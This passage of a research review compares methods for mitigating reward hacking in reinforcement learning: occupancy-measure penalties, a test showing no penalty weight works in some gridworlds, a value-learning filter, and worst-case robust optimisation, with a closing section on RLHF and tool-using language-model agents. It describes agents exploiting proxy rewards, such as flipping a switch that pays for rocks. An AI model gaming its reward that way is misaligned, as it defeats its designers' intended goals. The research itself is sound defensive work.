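| State occupancy χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy without a penalty did far worse than the base policy in every environment. The advantage of occupancy penalties was clearest in glucose control. The best action penalty scored −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6, while the χ² penalty on state-action occupancy scored −47.6. That improvement over the base policy was 86% of what training on the true reward achieved. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as the base policy, but lets the patient's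 glucose drift far outside the healthy range. In the pandemic simulation, even the best penalty achieved only about a fifth of the possible improvement.

The traffic results are an exception to the general pattern, because penalties on state occupancy alone did no better there than penalties on actions. The χ² version barely improved on the base policy, and the KL version had a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand, so at least one run must have performed very badly. The theorem covers state-only penalties only if the rewards do not depend on the action. A KL penalty on state occupancy gave the best result in the pandemic simulation, so χ² was not always better than KL.

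All the penalised results use the coefficient that gave each method the best true return, which a designer who doesn't know the true reward could not identify. This is less of a problem for the occupancy penalties, which Laidlaw and colleagues report performed well over a wider range of coefficients than the action penalties. With only five runs per setting, small differences between methods are uncertain. In the tomato grid, two of the penalised methods beat training on the true reward, which was supposed to be an upper limit. RLHF had no such limit to compare with, because the larger reward model could itself be hacked with enough optimisation.

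### A test in which no penalty weight works

A penalty strong enough to prevent hacking may also prevent the improvement the designer wants. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four small grids by comparing three policies. The base policy was trained in a safe version of each grid, where hacking was impossible. The hacking policy was trained on the proxy in the full version, and the intended policy was trained on the true reward. The researchers checked whether any penalty weight κ > 0 would give the intended policy a higher penalised proxy return than both of the others.

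Let D_I and D_H be the divergences of the intended and hacking policies from the base policy. If the hacking policy has the highest proxy return, a suitable κ exists exactly when the intended policy also improves on the base policy's proxy return J̃_0 and

(J̃_I − J̃_0)/D_I > (J̃_H − J̃_0)/D_H

In words, the intended policy must gain more proxy reward per unit of divergence than the hacking policy. The table shows the percentage of ten random seeds for which a suitable κ existed. Because the learned policies were deterministic, Opryshko and colleagues made them random in two ways. A softmax policy gives higher probability to actions with higher estimated values, and an ε-greedy policy picks an action at random 5% of the time and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimated value.

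| Policies | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, no weight on the divergence penalty worked. At each step, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each diamond it has delivered and loses 1 for each rock, but it can flip a switch that makes the proxy reward give 10 for each rock. The proxy reward from this hack is so large that it can easily outweigh the penalty for the larger divergence.

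These results show that the penalised objective can rank policies badly, and that choosing κ more carefully does not always help. They are weaker evidence of what ORPO would learn, because Opryshko and colleagues did not train any policies with it. An optimiser can choose from the whole polytope, and might find a policy that is better than the base policy but is not the intended one. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees no more than an improvement over the base policy. In their own version of the tomato grid, training raised the true return from 5.86 to 9.17, although the ranking test found a suitable κ for at most 30% of seeds in Tomato Watering.

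The percentages also depend on how the policies were made random. Switching from softmax to ε-greedy raises the figure for χ² from 0% to 60% in Box Moving and lowers it from 100% to 40% in Absent Supervisor. The test used only four small grids and one kind of base policy, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is in larger environments.

Opryshko and colleagues offer an alternative that requires initial data free of reward hacking instead of a base policy. Before learning from a surprising new experience, their agent simulates further training with and without it, and discards the experience if the policy trained without it is better by the agent's current estimates. This method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all four grids and in three simulated robot tasks. It fails if the agent initially estimates that the wrong behaviour has high value. It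 also made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower in the robot tasks.

### Planning for the worst correlated reward

ORPO trains on one proxy and limits the damage if that proxy is wrong. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead consider every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy, and look for the policy whose worst-case return across these rewards is highest. This is a max-min problem, in which the agent chooses a policy to maximise the return while an imaginary adversary chooses the reward to minimise it.

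The adversary's best choice has a simple form. Write the rescaled true reward as

z = q z̃ + √(1−q²) u

where u has mean 0 and variance 1 under d_0 and no correlation with the proxy. The adversary can choose only u. Let g be the proxy improvement in standard deviations. The worst u assigns low values to the pairs that the new policy visits more often than the base policy, apart from the part of this change that the proxy already accounts for. The remaining change has size √(χ² − g²), so the worst-case improvement is

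q g − √(1−q²) × √(χ² − g²)

For the driver who always goes fast, this is −0.219, exactly the true change. The driver has only three state-action pairs, which leaves two possible choices of u, and the true reward happens to be the worse one. The bound behind ORPO gave −0.224. In general, the max-min value is at least as high as ORPO's bound for the same q, but both are positive exactly when g > √((1−q²)χ²). The new method therefore certifies the same policies as better than the base, but it ranks policies by their actual worst case instead of a looser estimate. This resembles the worst case over an angle that Karwowski and colleagues use, with the correlation under the base policy as the cosine of the angle.

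If the adversary may choose any reward, it can choose implausible ones. Liu and colleagues therefore also give a version in which the true reward is a sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration, with unknown non-negative weights. The designer can then see from the worst-case weights which features the policy is most likely to neglect.

They also found that ORPO's classifier received too few updates in each round. As a result, it underestimated the ratio d/d_0 for unfamiliar pairs, and the trained policies still visited pairs that the base policy never did. Training the classifier for longer greatly reduced these visits. However, better estimates require many more samples. The error bound that Liu and colleagues prove shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as many.

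Liu and colleagues used the same five kinds of environment, with five seeds for each. The max-min policies had competitive true returns and higher worst-case returns than ORPO, even when ORPO had the better classifier. When the evaluation used features missing from training, the general max-min method lost little, while the version with known features did worse. In the traffic and pandemic simulations, they also drew 1,000 sets of feature weights for each of several correlations. The general method usually had the highest average return and the lowest variance, but the methods became harder to distinguish as the correlation fell.

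A method that optimises the worst-case return should do well on it, so the competitive true returns and the tests with other rewards are stronger evidence. The evaluation also left out runs that reached state-action pairs the base policy never visits, where the worst case is unbounded, and reported the occupancy of those pairs separately. The designer still has to assume a value for the correlation. Liu and colleagues tried several values in each environment and kept the one that gave the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. Unlike the tuning of ORPO, this procedure does not use the true reward, but they acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the value.

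### Single replies and longer tasks

The RLHF column in the results has no separate figures for occupancy penalties because they are the same as action penalties there. RLHF usually treats the prompt as the state and the whole reply as one action, after which the process ends. The policy doesn't affect the prompt distribution ρ, so d(s,a) = ρ(s)π(a|s), and the ratio of two policies' occupancies equals the ratio of their action probabilities. The RLHF experiment could therefore only compare χ² penalties with KL penalties.

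One can also treat each token, a word or part of a word, as a separate action and the text so far as the state. Each state has only one history, so the ratio of two policies' occupancies is the product of the ratios of their token probabilities up to that point. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Laidlaw and colleagues use this to prove that the occupancy KL equals the expected discounted sum of the KL divergences for the individual tokens. The χ² divergence contains no logarithm, so the equality holds for it only when the whole reply counts as one action.

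Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two kinds of penalty to differ when language models act over several turns of conversation or use tools. Their proof that the penalties are equal for token generation requires a deterministic process, and users' answers and tools' outputs are not deterministic. But the two KL penalties remain equal despite this randomness if the state is the full transcript, because the probabilities of those answers and outputs are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio.

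The difference appears when the state describes the agent's surroundings instead of its history. Suppose an agent maintains a database, and the state is the database's contents. Many different sequences of commands can produce the same contents. A penalty on state occupancy ignores a change in wording that has no effect on the database, while a penalty on actions treats it like any other change of the same size in the probabilities. But if a command has a small chance of irreversibly deleting the records, a slightly higher chance at each step adds up over a long task, as it did for the agent that slipped into the bad state, and the occupancy of the empty database reflects this accumulated risk.
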